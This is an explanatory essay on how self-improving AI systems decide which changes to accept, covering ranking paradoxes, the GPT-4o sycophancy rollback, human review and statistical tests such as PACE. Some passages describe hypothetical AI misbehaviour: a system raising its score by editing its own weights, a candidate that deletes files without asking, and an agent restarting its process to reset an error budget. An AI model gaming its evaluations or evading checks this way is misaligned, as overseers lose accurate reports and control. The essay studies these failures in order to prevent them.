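Y beats X until Z is added, and then X beats Y, even though X, Y and the weights haven't changed. Z is strong on criteria 3 and 4, where Y led X. Z takes a large share of those criteria, which cuts Y's lead on criterion 4 from 0.60 to 0.30. X's lead on criterion 5 falls only from 0.20 to 0.18.

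Wedley and Wijnmalen's simplest fix is to keep the unit of measurement fixed. X and Y keep their original scores, and the analyst measures Z on the same scale, even if the shares then add up to more than 1. The totals become 0.477 for X, 0.523 for Y and 0.684 for Z, so X is the worst of the three options, although it had come first with the moving scale. Another fix is to keep the shares but adjust the weights whenever the unit changes, which also puts Z first and X last.

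A self-modifying system could have the same problem if it scored each version as a share of its archive's total, because adding one candidate could then reverse the order of two old ones. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) extends the problem to AI leaderboards, where adding models can reverse existing rankings. This cannot happen on a leaderboard that adds absolute scores with fixed weights, because each model's total doesn't depend on the other models.

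The numbers used to record people's judgements can also change a ranking. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, examine a NASA exercise in which astronauts compared possible features of a space habitat in pairs. In NASA's manual, "more important" counts as 2 and "equally important" as 1. With these values, the standard AHP calculation for six of the features ranks trash removal above a table. If "more important" counts as 6, the table ranks higher, even though the judgements are the same. A geometric mean leaves the two tied in both cases.

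Thomas Saaty, who invented the AHP, and his colleague Luis Vargas defended some reversals, arguing that a new option can legitimately change the decision. If engineers learn from a new candidate that an assistant can be far more cautious with no loss of task success, they may reasonably decide that they had been asking for too little caution. But they can then change the weights openly and score every version again. The arithmetic of shares can cause a reversal even when nobody has learned anything from the new candidate.

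### A new signal dilutes an old one

Developers often add a new measurement to a combined score because the old ones miss something. If the weights must still add up to 1, every older measurement loses influence, even if nobody decided it matters less.

Suppose a company scores a chatbot's answers for quality and then adds users' ratings to the score. An honest answer gets 80 for quality and 60 from users, while a flattering one gets 60 and 90. On quality alone, the honest answer scores 20 points higher. If users' ratings have weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer scores higher when 30w > 20(1 − w), or w > 0.4.

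Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. An update made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's staff made the changes, not the model, but they still had to decide whether the new version should replace the current one.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such models on a combination of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with the Model Spec, its published principles for model behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary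 reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

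The user trial was a weak check on this change because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had added to the training rewards. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to do well on both the training rewards and the trial.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, published on May 2, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability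 or flaws in personality block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers.

OpenAI did not report training the same model without the new signal, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy that signal caused. Dilution can also be harmless. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models use tools for financial tasks, averages nine metrics. A language model judge scores six of them, so it has two thirds of the weight. Giving the judge and the three calculated metrics equal weight leaves the ranking of 13 models almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.974). In the chatbot example, dilution changed the winner because the new signal strongly favoured the answer that the old one ranked lower.

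### The system edits the weights

A system that can edit its weights can change how its combined score trades one objective against another, though many current methods do not allow this. *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) describes self-improvement algorithms that revise an agent's harness while the procedure for improving the harness stays the same.

When a system can edit the weights in its combined score, whether an edit counts as an improvement can depend on which weights are used to score it. If each candidate is scored with its own weights, the system can easily cheat. The assistant in the earlier table could raise its combined score from 70 to 80 by putting all the weight on truthfulness, without changing anything it does for users.

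Scoring each candidate with the incumbent's weights prevents this, but an accepted candidate can still change the weights used to judge the next one. Suppose a candidate raises task success from 60 to 61 and also doubles the weight of task success. Under the old, equal weights, its score rises from 70.0 to 70.3, so it passes. The next candidate, C, deletes files without asking and scores 72, 80 and 58. Under the old weights, C would score 70.0, below the incumbent's 70.3, and fail. Under the new ones, it scores 70.5 against the incumbent's 68.0, so it passes, and caution falls by twelve points.

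Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoids this in theory because its utility includes the effects of all later changes, so a proof that the edit was worthwhile would have to account for C. An ordinary benchmark measures only what the candidate does now. A change to the weights has no immediate effect on that behaviour, so it can pass unnoticed if it comes with any small improvement. This can happen by accident, and whether an agent would want to edit its weights is a separate question.

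### Do the usual repairs work?

Keeping the weights and scales fixed, where the system cannot edit them, prevents the cycles caused by percentage scoring and the reversals caused by shares, and stops the system from changing the exchange rate. It does not address a changing mix, since the assistant whose caution fell from 80 to 60 had fixed weights throughout. It also does not stop a system from learning to exploit the test. Moser and colleagues point out that even if the test is hidden, a record of which candidates it accepted can help a system predict the test's decisions.

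Weights sometimes need to change because people discover a mistake or want to add an objective. The engineers can then score both the incumbent and the candidate under the old and new formulas. If the chatbot moved from honest to flattering answers, its score would fall from 80 to 60 under the old formula but rise from 70 to 75 under the new one, which weights quality and users' ratings equally. The engineers would then know that the improvement depended on their change to the formula, although this would not prove that the new formula was wrong.

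A direct way to handle a changing mix is to set a floor, which is a fixed minimum for an objective. With a floor of 70 on caution, the assistant in the first example would stop after five updates, with scores of 65 and 70. That is the best point in the table by the engineers' own values. To set this floor, they only need to know the level below which their weights stop being right, not how much each point below it is worth.

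A floor helps only if it is high enough. In the example with percentage gains, a floor of 8 on both objectives would block the move to (16, 5), but a floor of 5 would permit the entire cycle. The floor also has to stay fixed. If the engineers define it as 90% of the incumbent's score, a system that starts at 80 can fall to 72 and then to 64.8. Even a fixed floor doesn't protect scores above it, so an assistant at 95 on caution could lose 25 points before reaching a floor of 70. OpenAI's promise to let behavioural problems block a launch is a kind of floor, although it depends partly on people's judgement.

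Reporting the objective vector beside the total is the easiest of these repairs. A reader who sees "80, 60" next to "140" can tell that caution has fallen and ask whether the exchange was worth it. But someone has to look, which becomes unlikely when a system makes thousands of changes. The vector also contains only what people chose to measure. OpenAI, for example, had many separate evaluations, but none tracked sycophancy.

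With separate scores, engineers also have to decide which trade-offs are good. In the translation experiments, Sarashina lost 0.04 of accuracy and gained 0.16 of readability, while Llama lost 0.05 and gained 0.23. Llama's trade-off looks slightly better on these figures because it gained more readability for each point of accuracy lost, but the judge preferred Sarashina's new translations and Llama's old ones. An accuracy floor of 0.65 would have rejected both changes.

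## What should decide when a change is a real trade-off?

Candidate C raises the assistant's task success by twelve points and lowers its caution by twelve. Dominance does not rank C against the incumbent, and more accurate scores would not help. A weighted sum ranks them, but only after the engineers agree on weights. Economists and philosophers have worked out several other rules for choosing between options when some interests gain and others lose. They mostly had people in mind, but the rules can also be applied to objectives.

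### Counting the objectives that improve

The simplest rule accepts a candidate if it wins on more objectives than it loses. It needs no weights or units because it depends only on which of two scores is higher. But it can accept a series of changes that leads back to the starting version. Suppose there are three versions, unrelated to the assistant's candidates, where A scores (3, 2, 1), B scores (2, 1, 3) and C scores (1, 3, 2). A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three objectives.

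1. The system starts at A. C is worse on the first objective but better on the second and third, so it replaces A.
2. B is better than C on the first and third objectives, so it replaces C.
3. A is better than B on the first and second objectives, so the system returns to A.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle among voters in 1785. If there are no ties, three versions can form a cycle only if each of them comes last on some objective.

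Judging each change by how many objectives it improves can also make a system worse over a series of changes. A system that scores (5, 5, 5) on three objectives can move to (6, 6, 0), then (7, 0, 1), then (0, 1, 2). Each change improves two of the three scores, but the final version is worse than the first on all of them.

The rule also ignores how much each score changes. The assistant's candidates C and D each win on one objective, lose on one and tie on the third, so counting treats them alike even though C loses twelve points and D loses one.

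### Arrow's theorem

A cleverer way of counting would not solve the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining voters' rankings has to give up something that most people would want. The proof also applies to objectives if each one ranks the versions by score. With at least two objectives and three versions, no rule that uses only these rankings can meet all of these conditions:

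- Whatever the rankings are, the rule puts all the versions in a complete and transitive order.
- If every objective ranks one version above another, so does the rule.
- The rule's ranking of two versions depends only on how the objectives rank those two.
- No objective always gets its way regardless of the others.

Majority counting fails the first condition because it isn't transitive, and dominance fails it because it isn't complete. Giving a version one point for every rival it beats on every objective breaks the third condition, because adding a new version can reverse the order of two old ones, as it did with the shares in the Analytic Hierarchy Process. A rule that always puts caution first breaks the fourth condition.

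To avoid the impossibility, the engineers need more information than the rankings contain. Scores alone are not enough. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains if each scale has its own arbitrary unit and zero, because a gain on one scale then can't be compared with a loss on another. If the engineers can compare a point of caution with a point of truthfulness, they can use a weighted sum. If they can compare levels, for example by judging that 60 on caution is as bad as 50 on truthfulness, they can protect whichever objective is worst off. If every scale has a meaningful zero, they can multiply the scores. The benchmarks don't include any of these comparisons, so people have to make them.

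### Could the gains cover the losses?

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for policies that help some people and hurt others. A policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do so.

A version of a system can "pay" if someone can adjust it to give back some of its gains. Medical software that detects a disease often has such an adjustment, a threshold for how suspicious a scan must look before the software flags it. A lower threshold catches more people with the disease (higher sensitivity) but wrongly flags more healthy people (lower specificity). Here are invented figures for two programs, with sensitivity first and specificity second, in per cent:

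| Program | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 90, 60 | 75, 90 |
| New | 95, 65 | 70, 85 |

Suppose a hospital uses the old program with the low threshold, and someone proposes the new one with the high threshold. Sensitivity would fall from 90 to 70 and specificity would rise from 60 to 85. The change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, because lowering the new program's threshold would give a sensitivity of 95 and a specificity of 65, both higher than the hospital has now.

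Going back to the old program also passes the test, because raising its threshold would give 75 and 90, which is better than 70 and 85 on both. Tibor Scitovsky pointed out this kind of reversal in 1941 and suggested accepting a change only if it passes the test and the change back does not. His rule would reject both changes here, leaving the trade-off unresolved. With three or more versions, a series of changes can pass even his stricter test and still end at the original version.

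The larger objection is that the compensation is hypothetical. A patient whose cancer the new program misses gets no benefit from a threshold that the hospital could have chosen but didn't. If the hospital does choose it, the result is a Pareto improvement on the old program, so the strict rule would accept it anyway. The test is therefore better for finding candidates than for accepting them. When a trade-off passes, the engineers should make the adjustment and then test the adjusted version.

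### Putting one objective first

Many people would say some objectives should come before others. A lexical ordering does this the way a dictionary orders words. It ranks versions by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break a tie.

If the assistant's engineers rank caution first, truthfulness second and task success third, candidate C fails on caution. A passes because it ties with the incumbent on caution and wins on truthfulness. D fails because it loses a point of truthfulness, so its fifteen extra points of task success don't count.

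A lexical ordering leads to large losses on the lower objectives when the top objective can always go up a little. One more confirmation question might raise caution from 70 to 70.1 and cut task success from 60 to 55. The rule accepts this question and then the next, until the assistant asks about everything and finishes almost no tasks. The lower objectives matter only when the top scores are exactly equal, which rarely happens if the engineers measure them finely. If the tests are noisy, a chance difference in caution could decide whether a change is accepted.

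If the engineers treat differences of up to one point of caution as ties, that brings back cycles. With caution first and task success second, the system can move from (70, 60) to (69, 65) and then to (68, 70), since each step counts as a tie on caution and raises task success. The original beats the latest version by two points of caution, so the rule accepts a change back to it.

A floor limits the priority of the protected objective, which comes first only below the floor. Some other rule decides above it. This stops the assistant from giving up all its usefulness for tiny gains in caution, but it treats losses of the same size very differently. With a floor of 70, a fall in caution from 71 to 70 carries no penalty, while a fall from 70 to 69 is unacceptable whatever the assistant gains.

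Floors need some care in other ways:

- If the incumbent scores 50, a floor of 70 would reject a candidate that scores 65, even though it is safer. The rule should accept progress towards the floor.
- A floor of zero risk may rule out doing anything. Every deletion has some chance of removing a file that someone wanted, so only an assistant that never deletes files could meet it.
- Two floors can conflict, as with privacy and human oversight, and someone then has to decide which one gives way.

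Floors are still the best of these rules for protecting a few essential properties, mainly because people can understand the commitment. They don't help with ordinary trade-offs in which every property stays above its floor.

### Bargaining between objectives

John Nash approached the problem in 1950 as a negotiation. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Nash's solution chooses the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. For objectives, with dᵢ as the fallback score on objective i, the product is:

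N(x) = (f₁(x) − d₁) × (f₂(x) − d₂) × … × (fₖ(x) − dₖ)

The rule considers only versions that are at least at the fallback on every objective. Otherwise two losses could multiply into a gain.

Nash proved that, when the set of possible agreements is convex, this is the only solution with four properties. It leaves no Pareto improvement available, treats the parties alike, doesn't depend on the units, and doesn't change when unchosen options are removed. The third property is an advantage over a weighted sum. If the engineers start scoring caution out of 10 instead of 100, every product shrinks by the same factor and the ranking stays the same.

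But the fallback can decide the result. These are the products for the assistant under two fallbacks that differ only on caution:

| Version | Task success, truthfulness, caution | Fallback of 50, 70, 50 | Fallback of 50, 70, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 60, 80, 70 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| A | 64, 83, 70 | 3,640 | 12,740 |
| B | 57, 80, 68 | 1,260 | 4,760 |
| C | 72, 80, 58 | 1,760 | 12,760 |
| D | 75, 79, 70 | 4,500 | 15,750 |

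The rule rejects C when the fallback on caution is 50, but accepts it and ranks it slightly above A when the fallback is 0. The decision changes at a fallback of 48. A higher fallback protects an objective more because the same loss takes away a larger share of the margin above the fallback.

The incumbent doesn't work as the fallback here, although it seems the natural choice. None of A, C and D changes all three scores, so each has a gain of zero on at least one objective and therefore a product of zero. Even A doesn't count as an improvement under this rule.

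Workers who reject a wage offer have a real fallback, because they can strike or find other jobs. An objective has no such alternative, so the engineers have to invent its fallback, which takes much the same judgement as choosing weights.

### Do some trade-offs have no right exchange rate?

Perhaps the engineers can't find the right weights because there aren't any. The philosopher Ruth Chang defends a view of this kind. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, starts from the small-improvement argument, which she credits to Ronald de Sousa. One of her examples compares a cup of coffee with a cup of jasmine tea:

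1. You taste both and judge that neither tastes better to you.
2. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup.
3. The more fragrant tea would still not taste better than the coffee.
4. If the first tea and the coffee were equally good, anything better than the tea would also be better than the coffee. The more fragrant tea is better than the first tea but not better than the coffee, so the first tea and the coffee are not equally good.

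The tea is therefore neither better than the coffee, nor worse, nor equally good. The same seems true of a choice between careers in law and philosophy. If neither career is better, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary doesn't necessarily make law the better choice, although it would if the two had been equally good.

Many philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Chang disagrees. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they are not equally creative. Imagine a line of sculptors from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi, a very bad one, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. Chang thinks that one small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is also comparable with every sculptor up the line, including Michelangelo.

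If so, two things can compare in a fourth way, which Chang calls being on a par. Chang's later paper *Hard Choices* defines this by the difference in value between them. When one is better, the difference favours it, and when they are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference isn't zero but favours neither. This tends to happen when two things are good to a broadly similar degree but in very different ways.

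Engineers can run the small-improvement test on their own judgements. Suppose they compare a version of the assistant that gives thorough answers with one that gives brief answers, and judge that neither is better. They then raise the brief version's truthfulness by a point and still judge that neither is better. No weighted sum can match both judgements, because if the two original versions have the same total, the improved brief version must have a higher total than the thorough one.

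Even if such versions were on a par, switching freely between them would not be safe. A system could move from the improved brief version to the thorough one, and then to the original brief one, which is worse than the version it started with.

### Ignorance or vagueness?

One reply is that one option is better, or the two are exactly equal, and we just can't tell which. Chang answers that you are the authority on whether coffee or tea tastes better to you, so there is no hidden fact for you to miss. She adds that ignorance doesn't explain some other cases well either. A hiring committee may study two philosophers' work thoroughly and conclude, on positive evidence, that neither shows more talent.

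The reply is much stronger in the assistant's case than in the tea case, because nobody has this kind of authority over how many files people will lose or how much the losses will matter to them. If the engineers can't rank C against the incumbent, they should first find out what C would delete.

A second reply is that "better" is vague. John Broome's *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter in a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. The colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and those near the purple end definitely aren't. The colours in between are borderline cases of "redder", and nobody needs a new relation to describe them. Broome thinks that hard choices are likewise borderline cases of "better".

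Broome once relied on a "collapsing principle", which says that if X is definitely not redder than Y, but it is unclear whether Y is redder than X, then Y is definitely redder, because Y seems to have the advantage. Under this principle, a pair where neither is redder and the two aren't equal can only be a borderline case.

Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions. Luke Elson gives the example of preferring holidays in large countries but not caring about size beyond that. Ireland definitely isn't large, and France is borderline. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, while it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, but that could be true only if France were definitely large. Broome regards the example as contrived and still thinks the principle may hold in common cases.

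He puts more weight on the observation that colours seem to get gradually closer to being redder than the orange as we move through the unclear zone towards red. Vagueness explains this, because more and more ways of making "redder" precise would count them as redder. It is harder to explain if every colour in the zone is definitely not redder. *Incommensurability as vagueness* defends a similar view without the collapsing principle, although it admits that the view has not been popular.

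Chang objects that if hard choices were cases of vagueness, they would be too easy to resolve. When it is unclear whether a man counts as bald, we can draw the line wherever we like. She thinks we would be wrong to settle a choice between two careers that way.

The argument also assumes that our judgements should be transitive. Someone could instead say that the coffee is as good as either cup of tea, and accept that "equally good" doesn't always carry over from one pair to the next. Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, contends that the argument can't show that options are incomparable unless we already have a reason to give up completeness rather than transitivity.

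For an acceptance rule, the disagreement matters mostly because it affects what to do next. If one version is better and the engineers don't know which, they should run more tests. If "better" is vague, they can agree on a range of reasonable weights, accept changes that pass under all of them, and settle the rest by picking a weight in the range. If two versions are on a par, neither more testing nor a more precise weight will show which is better, and somebody has to choose. The system can't get the answer from the scores alone in any of these cases.

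### Which trade-offs should go to people?

Most trade-offs don't need human review, and reviewing every one would be slow. The engineers might decide in advance that the assistant can give up one point of truthfulness for at least ten of task success, as long as truthfulness never falls more than two points below the original's. D would then pass without a review. A person should review C, because it deletes files that users may never get back. A person should also review any change to the weights, floors or tests, even if no score falls, because it affects every later decision.

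Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, propose a similar division for AI systems that do AI research. Before a project starts, human researchers would sort the expected actions into risk tiers. Routine work would go ahead at full speed. Changes that are harder to reverse, such as those to the next model's training process or evaluations, would need a written case and human approval. Creating or promoting a successor model would always need approval.

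AI companies already check their models at several points. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company contains models in sandboxes (isolated test environments) during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely while staff use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment when it releases them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI also said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was still working towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation.

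An agent that edits its own instructions could make many trade-offs without a new training run, so it might never trigger such a requirement. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, nobody has settled which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. The institute, a US non-profit, launched the project in August 2026 with the Future of Life Institute and an $875,000 grant. The project aims to set risk thresholds and ways of escalating decisions about systems that can modify their own behaviour. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the institute's research director, Krystal Jackson, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which set-ups need stronger safeguards.

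Review causes delays. Suppose an agent proposes 50 changes a day, a fifth of them need a review, and each review takes an hour. A single reviewer who works eight hours a day would have ten hours of reviews to do, and would be a full working week behind after 20 days. The reviewer would be tempted to skim. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, proposes that AI developers publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it, which would at least make this gap visible.

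Waiting is usually safe if the current version is safe. If the current version is doing harm, the engineers need a faster route, such as permission to restore an earlier, tested version immediately and hold the review afterwards.

Reviewers can also be wrong. People approved the sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. Another reviewer would not have helped if that person had trusted the same user trial. Financial regulators also doubt that it is enough to have a human in the loop, a person who approves or checks an AI system's decisions. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more.

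McKee sets a more demanding standard for human control. Someone must be able to notice when things go badly wrong, object to the decision, halt the system and undo what it did, and that person must also stand to lose something by keeping quiet. A reviewer who sees only a combined score and an "approve" button can hardly notice when things go badly wrong. For C, the reviewer would need the separate scores, examples of what C deleted, and a working copy of the incumbent to restore. It would also help if someone other than the assistant wrote the case for the change.

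It matters who has the final say. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The leaders are also responsible for the company's commercial success, so they face a trade-off between that and safety.

Arrow's theorem also applies to committees. If three reviewers each care most about a different objective, their votes can cycle from A to C to B and back to A, as the objectives did. McKee wants a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision. That person could break the cycle only by acting as what Arrow called a dictator, so other people need the power to challenge the decision and replace that person.

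## How can a system tell a real gain from noise or from a short-lived one?

Human reviewers and automatic rules both rely on test scores, which depend partly on luck. Many self-improving agents accept a candidate whenever it scores higher than the incumbent on a small set of tasks. Suppose the two are equally good, and on ten of 40 tasks one passes and the other fails. If each is equally likely to be the one that passes, the candidate scores higher when it passes at least six of the ten, which happens 38% of the time. A system that tests hundreds of such candidates will accept many changes that make it no better.

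Harmful changes sometimes pass too. Suppose a candidate is five points worse than the incumbent and the measured difference has a standard error of five points. The candidate passes about 16% of the time, and when it passes, it appears 2.6 points better on average. The system's records can therefore show repeated gains while its performance falls.

A researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and reports only the successes will report many false positives. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) argues that an agent makes the same mistake when it keeps every change to itself that raises its score.

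Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how misleading the scores can be. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, kept the best of four rewrites in each round, and tested the results on 600 questions not used for choosing. When the loop reused the same 16 questions to choose between rewrites, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the 600. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did, depending on the model and task.

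### Betting on the candidate

PACE is an acceptance rule that asks for stronger evidence. It works as follows:

1. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks, and ignore any task that both pass or both fail.
2. Start with an imaginary wealth of 1. On each remaining task, bet half of the current wealth that the candidate is the one that passed. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss halves it.
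3. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20.
4. Reject the candidate if the tasks run out first.

Both versions get the same tasks, so neither can win by getting easier ones. The candidate needs eight wins in a row to reach 20, ten wins if it loses once, or eleven if it loses twice.

The threshold of 20 limits the chance of accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent to 5%. With such a candidate, the bets are fair at best, so a gambler who starts with 1 finishes with at most 1 on average. If the wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time, a gambler who stopped there would average more than 1, which is impossible. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which gives a threshold of 1/α for any chosen error rate α.

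The argument holds whenever the gambler stops, so the system can check the wealth after every task and finish early. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because someone who keeps checking it and stops at the first good result will exceed the test's stated error rate.

The size of the bet limits which improvements PACE can detect. When each bet is half of the wealth, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks on which the versions differ. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but the rule will usually reject it even with many tasks. Smaller bets could detect it, but they would take longer to confirm a large improvement.

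The 5% limit also applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates could accept five on average. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee assumes one fixed candidate and fresh tasks. Picking the best of several candidates before the test invalidates the guarantee, and so does reusing the tasks in later rounds. ZayxShawn relies on experiments rather than proof to show that reuse does little harm.

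### How well does PACE work?

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. A separate language model proposed one edit to the agent's instructions in each round. The main tasks were school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with 40 for deciding which edits to keep and another 120 for checking those decisions.

In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction, so that removing it would be a large and real improvement. In the other, there was nothing so obvious to find, and the agent's answers varied randomly from one attempt to the next. An accepted change counts as false if accuracy on the 120 problems stayed the same or fell:

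| Experiment | Model | Keep if the score rose: changes per run | Share false | Change in accuracy | PACE: changes per run | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points | 1.0 | +57 points |
| Planted instruction | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points | 1.0 | +74 points |
| Nothing planted | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points | 0.3 | 0 points |
| Nothing planted | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points | 0.3 | −1 point |
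| Nothing planted | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 points | 0.0 | 0 points |

In the planted experiment, the simple rule also accepted changes that lowered accuracy. These made up 33% of its acceptances with the 1.5B model and 10% with the 3B model. PACE accepted only the real improvement, and it used about 18% fewer test problems because it could stop early. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, PACE gained 14 points and the simple rule gained 18, so the extra caution reduced the gain by 4 points.

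The experiments used only three to five runs in each setting, with one family of models and one proposer, and the agents edited only their instructions. The 20-point advantage with the 3B model is within the variation between runs. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems matched PACE in the planted experiment, so most of the benefit there probably came from demanding stronger evidence rather than from the betting. Without a planted instruction, every change that the simple rule accepted for the 3B model was false, but the model's accuracy didn't fall.

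An independent check by Hu and Tang was less favourable. Changes that made agents worse appeared in their exploratory runs, as in ZayxShawn's, but did not recur in their preregistered runs. None of the acceptance rules they tested reliably produced a better final version than the simple rule.

The researchers suggest a possible reason: an incumbent that got its place partly by luck has an inflated score on the reused questions, so later candidates have to beat it by a hidden extra margin. In the runs with 16 questions, when a change was accepted against an incumbent that the loop had already selected, its measured gain exceeded its real gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points that the researchers' model predicted for fresh questions. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The hidden margin could also block real improvements.

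How much evidence to demand also depends on the proposer. Suppose the real effects of proposals have an average of μ and a standard deviation of s, and the measured gain has a standard error of e. Under Hu and Tang's assumptions, if the errors of different candidates are independent, the rule with the best expected result for one round accepts a measured gain only above this threshold:

−μ × e²/s²

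Suppose proposals make the agent five points worse on average, with a standard deviation of five points, and the standard error is also five points. The threshold for accepting a proposal is then a measured gain of five points. With four times as many tasks, the standard error halves and the threshold falls to 1.25 points. Accepting any positive gain is best only if the average proposal has no effect. But a version of this threshold rule did no better than the simple rule over whole runs, perhaps because it accounts for only one round at a time and assumes fresh questions.

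Hu and Tang's most practical suggestion is for developers to set aside 64 questions that the loop never uses, score the original and current versions on them, and report the difference as the gain. This estimate is unbiased, though any single one can still be wrong by about six points.

### An error budget for the whole run

*Statistical Gödel Machines* limits the chance that a run ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement. Wu and colleagues do this by sharing one error budget, δ, across all the tests. One way to share it is to give test number k an error rate of:

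αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The proof that the budget holds is short:

1. Whatever happened earlier in the run, the chance that test k accepts a candidate that is no better than the incumbent is at most αₖ.
2. The chance of this ever happening is at most the sum of the chances for the separate tests, α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …
3. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the sum is δ × (1 − 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/3 − …), which never exceeds δ.

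There is therefore at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is a real improvement. If every one is, the system's performance never falls, provided the objective stays the same and the system changes only through these tests. The tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid on its own. The engineers must fix the candidate before they draw the tasks that will confirm it. They must also allocate the error rate before seeing any results, and each test uses up its share whether it succeeds or fails.

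This budget makes later tests harder to pass. If PACE used it, the required wealth would rise from 40 on the first test to 2,200 on the tenth, or from 10 wins in a row to 19.

Testing on fresh tasks also requires a large supply of them. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for a loop that tests up to K candidates in each of T rounds, using m new tasks per round. To keep the chance of any false acceptance in the run below δ, a candidate's measured gain must exceed √(2 ln(KT/δ)/m). With four candidates, 50 rounds and a δ of 5%, the required gain is about 13 points with 1,000 tasks per round and 4 points with 10,000. At 10,000 per round, the full run would need half a million new tasks. The formula allows for the worst case, and a paired test can need far fewer tasks if the versions' results rarely differ. But many real loops, including Self-Harness,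 reuse old tasks, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

### Keeping the test out of reach

The guarantee holds only if the system cannot change the test. Wu and colleagues put four things in a protected layer that no candidate may edit or bypass: the evaluator, access to the confirmation data, the code that runs the test, and the record of the remaining budget. Changing any of these requires a separate argument, because a test run under the old rule doesn't show that a new rule is sound.

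The budget record is easy to overlook. Suppose the assistant can restart its own improvement process, and each restart sets the test counter back to 1. If it restarted before every test, each test would get an error rate of 2.5%, and after 100 restarts the run could have accepted two or three useless changes on average, even though no one had altered the test itself.

Wu and colleagues accept that this makes the system less self-modifying than Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which could rewrite even its own proof searcher.

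### Was the shared budget worth it?

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that estimates the areas under curves by dividing each curve into intervals. There were 36 curves, and changes to the program altered the number of intervals. Because the researchers could calculate every version's true success rate, they knew exactly which changes were improvements. They ran each rule 2,000 times for 40 rounds:

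| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after a quick check on eight tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirm each change at a 5% error rate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirm with a shared budget of 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

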